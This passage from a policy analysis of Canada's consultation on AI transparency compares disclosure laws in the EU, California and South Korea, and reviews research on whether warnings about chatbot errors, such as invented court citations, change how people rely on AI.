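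The federal practice is useful evidence for ISED's third area because it shows that large organizations can complete a common template for very different systems and publish the results. But answering the questionnaire requires knowing what each system is for, so it would suit deployers better than developers of general-purpose models. Departments also assess themselves, and the Directive has no fines, so a business regulator could not simply copy its enforcement.

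### Standards and certification

A buyer who cannot judge a system card might look for a certificate instead. According to ISED, the Standards Council of Canada, a federal Crown corporation, accredits the organizations that certify companies' compliance with AI standards. It does not certify AI products itself. The 2026 strategy promised to renew funding for the Council's accreditation work.

The best-known of these standards is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organization manages the risks of the AI it develops, provides or uses. ISED lists it in the guide for managers, along with CAN/DGSI 101, a Canadian standard for small and medium organizations. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 means that an outside auditor found that the company's procedures met the standard, but it does not show how well any particular product works. The invoicing company, for example, could have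 excellent procedures for recording errors and approving updates while its assistant misreads a third of handwritten receipts.

The planned Trusted AI Certification program might come closer to what buyers want, because it is meant to help people and businesses identify responsible AI systems, not just well-run companies. ISED's discussion paper mentions the program but gives no criteria, so it is too early to know whether systems would have to pass an accuracy test to be certified.

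A useful certificate would state the product version, the task tested and the result, and would expire when the company switched to a new model. A simple "trusted" badge would be easier to recognize, but customers might take it as a promise about tasks nobody had tested.

### What a chatbot user is entitled to know today

The laws that help users of ChatGPT and similar products were mostly written for other purposes. They cover what a company claims much more than what it leaves out.

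The federal Competition Act prohibits companies from making false or misleading claims to promote a product. A company that makes a claim about performance must have properly tested the product first and be able to prove it. For example, a developer must have done such a test before advertising a hallucination rate of 2%. The developer does not have to advertise a rate, and customers have no general right to see the test.

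Provincial consumer laws go a little further. Quebec prohibits merchants from leaving an important fact out of what they tell consumers, and in Ontario a company can break the law by omitting a material fact if the omission tends to deceive. A consumer could argue that a chatbot's tendency to invent sources is such a fact. The company would reply that it displays a warning about mistakes, and the dispute would then be about whether such a vague warning is enough. These laws mainly protect people buying for personal use, so the bakery would have trouble relying on them.

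PIPEDA gives people the right to ask what personal information a company holds about them and how it uses it. Canadian rules generally don't require companies to disclose how well their products perform. The main exception is for medical devices, whose labels must state the intended use, and the performance specifications if people need them to use the device properly. These rules don't apply to a general-purpose chatbot as long as its developer does not sell or promote it for a medical purpose, even if thousands of Canadians ask it about their symptoms.

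None of these rules entitles a person preparing a court filing with a chatbot to know how often it invents cases, when its training data ends, or whether it looked up a citation or made it up. If a false answer causes a loss, the person may be able to sue, as Jake Moffatt did, but until then they depend on what the developer chooses to publish or what another country requires it to disclose.

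## Disclosure laws in the European Union, California and South Korea

In its discussion of capabilities and limitations, ISED cites laws in the European Union, California and South Korea. All three require companies to disclose information about their AI, but very little of what reaches the public is about a chatbot's everyday mistakes. The EU has the most detailed requirement to report where a system performs badly, but companies must report this to businesses, and the requirement covers only certain uses and will not apply until December 2027.

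The EU and ISED use the terms "provider" and "deployer" differently. In the EU, a provider is a company that develops a model or system and markets it under its own name, and a deployer is an organization that uses a system in its work. ISED would call the software company behind the invoicing assistant a deployer, but in the EU that company would be a provider and the bakery would be the deployer.

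| Duty | Who owes it | Who receives it | Applies from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: instructions for high-risk systems | Provider of the system | Deployers, and the public for many systems | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU: model's capabilities and limitations | Provider of a general-purpose model | Businesses building on the model | August 2, 2025 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
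| EU: technical file with test results | Provider of a general-purpose model | Regulators, on request | August 2, 2025 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU: summary of training data | Provider of a general-purpose model | Public | August 2, 2025 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California: transparency report | Frontier developer | Public | January 1, 2026 | US$1 million per violation, for large developers only |
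| California: frontier AI framework | Large frontier developer | Public | January 1, 2026 | US$1 million per violation |
| California: risks from internal use | Large frontier developer | State emergency office | January 1, 2026 | US$1 million per violation |
| California: training data documentation | Developer of generative AI offered to Californians | Public | January 1, 2026 | None specified |
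| South Korea: notice that a product uses AI | Supplier of generative or high-impact AI | Users | January 22, 2026 | 30 million won |
| South Korea: explanation of results | Supplier of high-impact AI | Users | January 22, 2026 | 30 million won for ignoring a corrective order |
| South Korea: safety measures for the largest models | Developer | Science ministry | January 22, 2026 | 30 million won for ignoring a corrective order |

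### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its use, such as screening job applicants, scoring credit or keeping a lift safe. According to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 13* of the Act, the provider must supply instructions for use that state the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy and the metric used, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. When appropriate, the instructions must also cover how well the system works for particular groups of people.

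This is close to a full description of a capability, with a task, conditions and an error rate. A vendor of résumé-screening software would have to tell an employer how accurate its rankings were, and whether they were less accurate for people trained abroad. Canada's failed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have required a public description of the same software, but not its error rate.

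Providers write these instructions for employers, but job applicants may be able to read them too. The AI Act requires providers to file an electronic copy in a public EU database for most of the sensitive uses it lists, though not in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

None of this applies yet. The duties for areas such as hiring and credit were to begin in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products such as lifts, the date is now August 2, 2028. EU legislators blamed delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. They published the change on July 24, 2026, the day after ISED opened its consultation. ISED's paper states that the AI Act "requires" deployers of high-risk systems to have access to information on capabilities and limitations, but this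 duty will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

Many existing products may never be subject to the rules. If a vendor puts its résumé software on the market before December 2027, the rules will apply only if the vendor later significantly changes the design. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*, a copy of the penalty provisions, lists a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for providers that breach their duties. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

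Neither an ordinary chatbot nor the invoicing assistant is high-risk under these rules. The high-risk list includes AI intended to help judges research the law, but not a chatbot that a litigant uses to prepare a court filing.

### What model providers owe to businesses

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. It requires their providers to prepare three main documents. Regulators can ask for a technical file that includes the model's test results. Businesses that want to build on the model get documentation that gives them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations". The public gets a summary of the content used for training, so people who use a chatbot have no right to read about its limitations.

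The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets the minimum contents of the business documentation, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable use rules, size and design, maximum input length, and the type and origin of its training data. It omits error rates and known failure modes. A provider could complete every item without mentioning that its model swaps the day and month in French dates, which is what the invoicing company most needs to know. The more general duty to give businesses a good understanding of the model ought to prevent this, but the Commission would have to decide in each case how much information is enough. Providers may also withhold trade secrets.

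Open-source models are exempt from the first two documents unless they are powerful enough for the EU to class them as posing "systemic risk". A software company that downloads a small open model therefore has no right under these rules to a description of the model's weaknesses. The provider must still publish the summary of the model's training data.

These duties have applied since August 2, 2025. Providers of models on the market before then have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training content* ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI).

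### The public summary of training data

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls its template a "common minimal baseline". Providers give the approximate size of the training data for each type of content, the date they last acquired any, and the kinds of sources they used. They list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content they collected, or fewer if they are small companies. They also state whether they trained on customers' conversations and name other companies' models that generated synthetic data for them.

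This is more than most developers had been willing to disclose, but the template's categories are very broad. The middle category for text runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens, so two providers could tick the same box even if one had used 10,000 times as much text as the other.

The person worried about medical posts on an old forum could look for the forum's domain. Finding it would show that the developer had collected material from the site, but not whether that material included the posts. The novelist would have more trouble, because the template does not call for book titles. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the summary is meant to make training data more transparent and to help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. It is not meant to explain how well a model works.

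Compliance was poor at first. In December 2025, the advocacy group Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's latest models still lacked meaningful summaries. OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions of their data in model cards. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) reports that an exhaustive search had found only five summaries by January 12, 2026, more than five months after the duty began.

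The number then rose quickly around August 2, 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules. Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, had found 39 summaries and thought another 20 models should have had one, which would mean about a third were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). AIAL later counted 80 summaries in *GPAI Training Transparency*. Some of the increase probably reflects new models and a longer search, but the timing strongly suggests that companies took the duty more seriously once they could be fined.

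The number of summaries has increased more than their quality. AIAL scored the 80 summaries for transparency and usefulness and found many of them vague, incomplete or hard to access. There is also no central place to find them. Kieran Maynard's *EU AI Act*, a personal website that collects the summaries, notes that each provider publishes its own in its own format. Although the EU standardized the questions, readers who want to compare the answers have to find them company by company or rely on a volunteer's collection.

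### Enforcement in the EU

The European Commission can now demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, test the model itself, and order the provider to restrict or withdraw it. Under *Article 101* of the EU's AI Act, it can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include supplying incorrect or misleading information and refusing access to the model. AIAL cites a Euractiv report that the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, is investigating compliance with the duty to publish training summaries.

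The July 2026 regulation also gave the AI Office oversight of most products built on the provider's own model, such as ChatGPT. Its officials can enter company premises, examine records and question staff. A company can face a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses to cooperate.

The AI Office must publish its decisions in these cases, including the company's name and any penalty. If it found that a chatbot's provider had broken the rules, the public could read the main reasons. This would help address ISED's complaint about self-reported information, but only after something had gone wrong.

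### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers far fewer companies. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, as the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

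A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, an amount only the most expensive models require. If the company and its affiliates also had more than US$500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or substantially modifies an old one. The report must give the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use, along with the company's website and a way to contact it. A developer could do this in half a page without saying what the model does badly or how often it is wrong. The list of languages also doesn't show how well the model works in each one. A model that supports French may still make twice as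 many mistakes in French as in another language.

Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which is SB 53's term for a safety framework. But the law defines catastrophic risk as the danger that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than US$1 billion in damage. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime by the model, or the model escaping control, so the definition doesn't cover failures such as a chatbot inventing court cases.

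Large developers regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and the public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request. Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

Lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it, reducing the maximum penalty from US$10 million to US$1 million and removing assessments of internal risks from the public disclosures, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Another analysis, by the California State Assembly, called the bill "a very light-touch approach". The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A company with US$10 billion in annual revenue would risk at most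 US$1 million per violation in California, compared with US$300 million in the EU.

There is less evidence on compliance in California than in the EU, partly because SB 53 lets a developer include the required information in a longer model or system card, which the large developers were already publishing. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework called for. OpenAI denied the accusation. The group could make it only because the framework was public.

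### California's training data law

A second California law, AB 2013, has applied since the same date and covers many more companies because it has no minimum size. According to a summary published by the news organization CalMatters, it covers generative AI systems released or substantially modified since January 1, 2022, and made publicly available to Californians. Developers must post documentation about their training data on their websites.

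The documentation includes a general description of the datasets and their sources or owners, the approximate number of items, and the period over which the developer collected them. It must also state whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The law also treats a company that fine-tunes someone else's model for public use as a developer. If the invoicing company did that and sold its assistant in California, it could have to provide documentation that Canada does not require.

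Much of what California's AB 2013 requires developers to disclose can be answered with a yes or no. Someone who learns that a chatbot's training data "includes personal information" still doesn't know whether it includes theirs. The law has no penalty of its own, so California would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair business practices.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

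South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Article 31 requires companies that offer products using generative or "high-impact" AI to tell users in advance that the product uses AI, and to label AI-generated output. If Quinn had been offered in South Korea, the company offering it would have had to tell users that it was AI, but not what it was authorized to promise.

High-impact AI means systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in areas such as health care, hiring, loans and public services. Article 34 requires companies that supply these systems to prepare and carry out a plan for explaining their results. As far as technically possible, the explanation covers the result, the main criteria behind it and an overview of the training data. The company must also have plans for managing risks, protecting users and keeping the system under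 human supervision. It posts the main points on its website but can leave out trade secrets.

The Act also uses the term "affected person" for someone like the job applicant, who fits none of ISED's three roles. Under its general principles, affected persons should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation. Like the rights in Quebec and in Bill C-36, this principle mainly concerns an individual result, not the system's error rate.

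Article 32 covers models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, a threshold of the same order of magnitude as California's. Their developers must identify and reduce risks and report to the science ministry on how they did so, but the public has no right to the report.

South Korea's fines are low, at up to 30 million won (about C$30,000), and the government said it would not impose any for at least the first year. Evidence from 2026 therefore shows little about how companies will behave once fines are possible. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative. The EU has a similar rule for most foreign providers of general-purpose models. Canada could require the same of developers that have Canadian customers but no Canadian office.

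### New York and Illinois

Two more American states will soon have comparable laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires frontier-model developers with more than US$500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines reach US$1 million for a first violation.

Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, which no other state had required. The audits would make developers' safety claims more credible, but users would learn little from them about ordinary errors because these laws mainly address severe risks.

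### What a chatbot user would learn

These laws would do little for a litigant who uses a chatbot to prepare a court filing, because none of them requires the company to tell the public how often the chatbot invents cases. In the EU, the provider may have to give test results to regulators, and businesses building on the model should learn about its limitations, but these disclosures don't go to the litigant. An SB 53 report might describe the chatbot's intended use as "general assistance", which would neither recommend it for legal research nor warn against it.

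Two of the laws require some indication of when a model's training data ends. The EU summary gives the latest date on which the provider acquired training data, and AB 2013 requires developers to disclose the period of collection. A careful reader could infer that the chatbot will have no information about later court judgments unless it can search. The date is only a rough guide, because a developer that collected data until June may have gathered very little about that spring's court decisions.

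None of the listed laws requires a chatbot to show whether it retrieved or generated a particular citation. According to the European Commission, the AI Act has required providers since August 2, 2026 to design systems so that people know they are interacting with AI. South Korea also requires a notice, but ChatGPT users already know they are using AI.

ISED says the EU, California and South Korea have introduced or proposed measures on "the capabilities and limitations of their systems and safety practices". This is accurate for the group as a whole, but readers could wrongly infer that chatbot users in San Francisco or Seoul have a right to a list of the product's weaknesses. Users in San Francisco are entitled to information about catastrophic risks and training data, and users in Seoul mainly to know that the product uses AI. A job applicant in Paris may eventually be able to read a hiring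 system's error rate, which is more than applicants in California or South Korea are promised.

### What already reaches Canada

Canadians can read most of what these laws make public, because companies post it on public websites. This includes the safety frameworks and transparency reports required in California, the training data documentation required by AB 2013, and the EU summaries. From late 2027, a Canadian employer considering a hiring system also sold in Europe may be able to look up its instructions in the EU database.

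Documents meant for businesses are less certain to reach Canada. A Canadian software company that doesn't sell in the EU probably has no right to the documentation that Article 53 requires. A developer may give it to all customers anyway, since preparing a separate version for Canada would be extra work. Otherwise, the company would have to negotiate for it.

Canadians also have no control over the information they receive under these laws. Conflicting federal law overrides SB 53, so the US Congress could end California's requirements without considering Canadian readers. If a developer's EU summary is incomplete, Canadians can complain publicly, but no Canadian regulator can order the company to correct it. A company that sells only in Canada may have no obligations under any of these laws.

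A Canadian duty to publish the same documents would therefore add little information about the largest developers. But it would let a Canadian regulator enforce the duty, and it could require the documents in French as well as English. It could also apply to domestic products that foreign laws do not cover, such as the bank's assistant.

Canada would gain more by requiring a short public statement of what a chatbot is for, how often it fails at its main tasks in English and French, when its information ends, and whether it looks up its answers. These laws do not give chatbot users such a statement.

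## Whether information about limits changes how people use AI

Public information about a chatbot's weaknesses helps users only if it changes what they do. ISED assumes it can, writing that information about what AI systems can do and how they were built shapes whether people "can rely on them appropriately". Researchers use a similar phrase, "appropriate reliance", to mean accepting an AI system's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

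Published information can improve how people rely on AI only if it reaches them and they read it, understand it, see that it applies to their task and act on it. Most experiments have tested only whether people act on it. General warnings have done poorly, and more specific information has done somewhat better.

### Who cited the fictitious cases

ISED's figure of 132 Canadian decisions with fictitious citations almost certainly comes from a running count by Courtready (2026), a legal technology company in Toronto. Both searched CanLII from January 2024, and Courtready's totals from just before and just after ISED's cut-off closely fit ISED's numbers. Courtready's April totals appear in *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* (2026), an opinion piece in National Magazine.

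| Period, from January 2024 | Decisions | Courts and tribunals | AI found or presumed | Party had no lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To March 10, 2026 (Courtready) | 111 | 42 | 82 | 87 (78%) |
| To March 2026 (ISED) | 132 | 44 | 96 | Not given |
| To April 13, 2026 (National Magazine) | 138 | 45 | 102 | 113 (82%) |

Courtready searched for decisions that discuss AI or use the phrases judges use when they can't verify a case. This search misses unpublished decisions and fake cases that nobody noticed, so the true number is probably higher. The company released its March figures along with a tool for checking citations, so it has an interest in making the problem look large. But its database is public, and anyone can look up the decisions.

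The last column matters most for ISED's argument. About four in five of these people were representing themselves. In *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, Courtready's co-founder, Macintosh Zheng (2026), argues that many of them turn to AI because they cannot afford a lawyer, and that a confidently worded, well-formatted list of cases gives them no reason to doubt it.

Lawyers have made the same mistake with much less excuse. In June 2026, one lawyer had to pay the Law Society of Ontario $31,150 in costs over AI-fabricated citations. An expert called it the highest such costs award from any Canadian court or tribunal, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).

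### Whether missing information was the cause

These people had some warning. Chatbots carried notices such as "AI can make mistakes", and several courts had told litigants about the problem. The Federal Court requires parties to disclose that they used generative AI in a filing, and Ontario requires them to certify that every case they cite is authentic. The Provincial Court of British Columbia warns lawyers and litigants on its web page *Conducting legal research* that AI tools can generate fabricated cases "complete with fake citations".

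The number of decisions rose anyway, from seven in 2024 to 80 in 2025 and 51 in the first three and a half months of 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that a worldwide database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, held about 712 decisions in late December 2025. By mid-May 2026 it had 1,434. An interviewee in National Magazine's *How to judge slop* recalls that after the first American cases made the front pages, many people expected word to spread and the problem to go away on its own.

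The counts could have risen even if warnings helped, because more people were using AI and judges were learning what to look for. Nobody knows how many litigants read a warning, checked their citations and removed the fakes. The Federal Court led the Canadian list in April despite its disclosure rule. The rule might be part of the reason, since judges can use declarations of AI use to decide which filings to check.

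Some individual cases are clearer. In August 2026, the Quebec Court of Appeal ordered a man to pay his ex-wife $1,000 after he cited four decisions that ChatGPT had made up, two of them supposedly from the Supreme Court of Canada. The Canadian Press' *Quebec man ordered to pay $1,000* (2026) reports that a lawyer he consulted had told him the cases did not exist, and that he filed his arguments without removing them. A model card could not have told him more than the lawyer did.

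He was probably unusual. A more typical litigant may have seen the notice about mistakes and taken it to mean a wrong date or a clumsy summary, not an invented judgment with a plausible name, court and number. Macintosh Zheng similarly argues that people who don't know that AI invents cases will sign Ontario's certificate in good faith. These people had general information but didn't know that the chatbot had not looked anything up. Better disclosure might have helped them, but it would have done less for the lawyers, whose profession had been discussing fake citations for two years.

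### Getting from the notice to the task

A warning on the chat screen reaches nearly every user, as long as the company keeps it there. EMARKETER's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* reports that ChatGPT and similar tools now show fewer disclaimers about medical advice. A model card stays online, but a litigant would have to know it exists and then find the relevant lines in a document that, in one case, is 319 pages long.

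People also stop noticing warnings they see all the time, which researchers call disclosure fatigue. The line "AI can make mistakes" appears under a muffin recipe and under a list of Supreme Court decisions, so it gives users no reason to check one more carefully than the other. ISED mentions a related danger with labels on AI-generated content. If labels are everywhere, people may discount them or assume that anything unlabelled is authentic.

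There is little direct evidence of fatigue with AI notices. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short passages of advice with a disclaimer in small print, in bold, in a banner at the top, or not at all. Presentation made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. But people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, so the question can't have measured influence well. One respondent said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its own limits, which increased their confidence in it.

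Technical figures can be hard for users to interpret. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) asks what 85% accuracy on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, would mean to an everyday user, and recommends plain summaries of expected performance.

Even a figure that everyone understands can mislead. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a research review, describes an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. On their own, the AI models identified the relevant conditions 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people using their usual sources. The models were old, such as GPT-4o, and people may do better with newer ones. Still, a card that reported the 94.9% would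 have been accurate about the model but a very poor guide to how well a patient would do with it.

Finally, the information has to fit the task. Someone who has heard about fake cases might look up each citation, find that the case exists and stop there. An article on Slaw, a Canadian legal website, identifies 28 decisions involving other kinds of AI error, including one in which the case was real but the quotation from it was fake. The Provincial Court of British Columbia's *Guidance on using AI to prepare for court* advises people to search for the judgment, read it themselves, and not use the AI's summary if it is inaccurate. These steps would catch both fake cases and fake quotations. The court also names CanLII as a free place to look. This advice is more useful than a general warning because it tells people what to check and how.

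### Experiments with general warnings

The most direct test used the wording of ChatGPT's own warning. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After students chose one, they received feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, supporting the other. Half the students also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% of the time without it.

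The trial's title slightly overstates its result. These students gave the AI's advice about half the weight that people typically gave advice in earlier experiments, so the warning had little trust to reduce. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The result is weak evidence of how a warning would affect a litigant who trusts a chatbot completely.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested warnings on a broader group of 400 participants, who answered difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. They answered alone, then again after seeing GPT-4o's advice, which was sometimes good and sometimes bad. One group saw the plain advice. The others saw it with a disclaimer, with the model's uncertain words highlighted, or in a form that only implied the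 answer.

All three changes could reduce reliance on bad advice, but people generally relied less on good advice too. Only the disclaimer improved people's ability to tell the two apart, and only on the logic questions. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice. For a court filing, general caution might be good enough, because citing a fake case does much more harm than missing a real one. For someone deciding whether a symptom needs urgent care, ignoring good advice could be as dangerous as following bad advice.

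Blanchard and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the wider literature, in which general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. They distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, which many experiments don't separate. They review an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which people became more sceptical of AI in general, but specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation influenced them just as much.

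### More specific information

Descriptions of where a system tends to fail look more promising. In a 2023 experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, people given such descriptions for three tasks caught more of the AI's errors and relied on it more appropriately. This is probably the best evidence for ISED's assumption, because the descriptions are very close to what a good list of limitations would contain. But it is only one experiment, and Blanchard and colleagues call the evidence for targeted information limited.

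Signals attached to each answer can help too. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarizes research showing that people are less likely to accept a wrong answer when it begins with words like "I'm not sure, but...", although the effect depends on the phrasing. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, links to sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers, but explanations made people trust right and wrong answers alike. A source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it sound complete. If a chatbot linked every case to its page on CanLII, users could spot a fake citation fairly easily without reading any documentation.

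Published error rates would be most valuable where people can't learn from experience. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five science, logic and probability questions with an AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer. The questions were hard enough that students in a preliminary test did no better than chance. When the researchers revealed the right answer after each conversation, people followed the assistant 67% of the time if it had a record of being right and 21% of the time if it had a record of being wrong. Without that feedback, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, and they relied on it no less than on one that was always right.

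Most users of a general-purpose chatbot are in the second situation. A litigant gets feedback only if the judge or the other side catches the error, and by then it is too late. An error rate could in principle replace the missing experience. Earlier experiments found that people rely more on a system described as more accurate, but the advice in those experiments was usually a simple prediction or a short text. Jones and colleagues knew of no study of persuasion by language models that systematically varied the accuracy people were told about. So it isn't known whether a user who reads that a model guesses on 59% of the hard questions it can't answer would check more of its answers.

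Teaching has had some success where notices have not. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues gave some French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how chatbots work and fail, with practice at judging answers. Two days later, pupils who had attended and pupils who had not solved science problems with a chatbot, using suggested prompts that sometimes left out important details. After accepting one of these poor prompts, pupils who had attended the workshop asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for those who had not. The workshop group's final scores were also modestly higher.

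The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to their timetables, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The researchers measured only short-term effects and did not test whether pupils checked facts against outside sources, which is what a litigant most needs to do.

Training does not fully protect people from AI errors either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free ones. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so it can't show whether the participants would have done even worse without the course.

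### Lessons from food and privacy labels

Nutrition labels, which governments have required for decades, usually have a small direct effect on shoppers. Clarke and colleagues' 2025 Cochrane review of calorie labels found that they reduced the calories people selected by about 1.8%, or 11 calories in a 600-calorie meal. Those labels showed people the figure as they chose their food, whereas a model card can't show people its information at the moment they decide how to use AI.

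Simpler formats may change behaviour more. After Chile put black warning symbols on the front of unhealthy products in 2016, purchases of sugary drinks that carried them fell by about a quarter. Chile also restricted advertising to children and sales in schools at the same time, so the decline can't be attributed to the symbols alone. Canada has required a similar front-of-package symbol since January 2026 for many foods high in saturated fat, sugar or sodium. An AI notice would be harder to simplify because a chatbot's error rate depends on the question, while a drink's sugar content is fixed.

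Food labels may have had their largest effect on manufacturers, whose changes to products also benefited shoppers who never read the labels. Shangguan and colleagues' 2019 analysis of earlier studies linked labelling to a 64% reduction in the artificial trans fat in products.

Privacy labels in app stores have a simple format that companies fill in themselves, and few people check them. In 2023, Mozilla compared the labels of 40 popular apps in Google's store with the apps' own privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80% of them. People who trusted those labels could have been worse off than people who ignored them.

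### Notices that shift the blame

"Check important info" is advice to the user, but the company can also cite it later in its defence. The opinion piece in National Magazine objects that courts have penalized lawyers and litigants without questioning the companies whose products make up the cases.

Blaming a chatbot rarely helps a litigant in court. *Nova Scotia court tosses out self-represented litigant’s appeal after he blames AI* (Mach, 2026) reports that the court considered the case "fundamentally tainted by the appellant's conduct". Adjudicators seem to make some allowance for what people could be expected to know. *Inconsistent consequences* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) reviewed 177 Canadian decisions on AI misuse up to June 2026. Self-represented litigants received a serious sanction, such as a costs order, in 15.3% of their cases, compared with 44.4% for parties with lawyers. More detailed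 warnings could reduce that allowance, because a litigant who had been told plainly that a chatbot invents cases would have trouble pleading ignorance.

Whether this would be fair depends on how easily the user can check. Looking up a case on CanLII is free and takes a few minutes, so it is reasonable to expect a warned litigant to do it. In other cases, a warning moves the risk to someone who has no practical way to reduce it. A patient can't look up whether a diagnosis is right, and a man selling his car to a dealership's chatbot can't look up what the dealership has authorized it to offer.

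Advertising can also cancel out the warning. Blanchard and colleagues note that the organization posting the disclaimer usually promotes the same tool as reliable, which encourages people to treat its answers as already checked. They doubt that disclaimers protect organizations much, and cite Air Canada, which failed to avoid responsibility for its chatbot. A developer whose general-purpose chatbot invents a legal precedent may have a better defence, because Air Canada's chatbot was answering questions about the airline's own fares.

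### Readers who act for other people

Supporters of disclosure can reply that most of these experiments test the wrong readers. A public document may help millions of people who never open it if a journalist, researcher, business buyer or regulator reads it and acts on it.

ISED's own case study is an example. Very few Canadians read tribunal decisions, but Courtready read enough of them to produce a count. Legal publications reported it, and almost certainly the same count then appeared in a federal consultation on AI. Something similar happened when Fortune noticed that OpenAI had changed its published hallucination rates within hours.

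Expert readers can also use details that would be of little use to the public. Allison-Hope and Wallace point to Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its models, which covers cases such as a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Anthropic publishes these reports so that governments, security teams and other developers can recognize similar threats, which they can do even if hardly any users of its chatbot read the reports.

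Buyers may have the most direct influence. If a bank compares error rates and chooses a model that guesses less often, all its customers get a better assistant. A developer that expects this has a reason to improve its product before publishing the figures, as food companies did with trans fat. For legal research, this might mean linking citations to real judgments or omitting them. Linking them would require cooperation from legal databases, many of which block AI tools, according to the opinion piece in National Magazine.

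The size of these indirect effects is unknown for AI. The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what companies publish, not whether anyone is safer or better informed as a result. Expert readers also need accurate and comparable figures, but they often have no assurance that hallucination rates are either. They also mostly watch the largest developers. Journalists will read OpenAI's next system card within hours, but probably nobody will review the notice on a car dealership's chatbot, so that notice has to influence customers directly.

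## Whether disclosure should be compulsory

Developers and deployers could publish better information without a law. To justify forcing them to, the government would have to show that:

1. users and businesses lack information they need
2. the market will not supply it
3. lawmakers can write a rule that produces useful information and not just more pages
4. the benefits are worth the costs.

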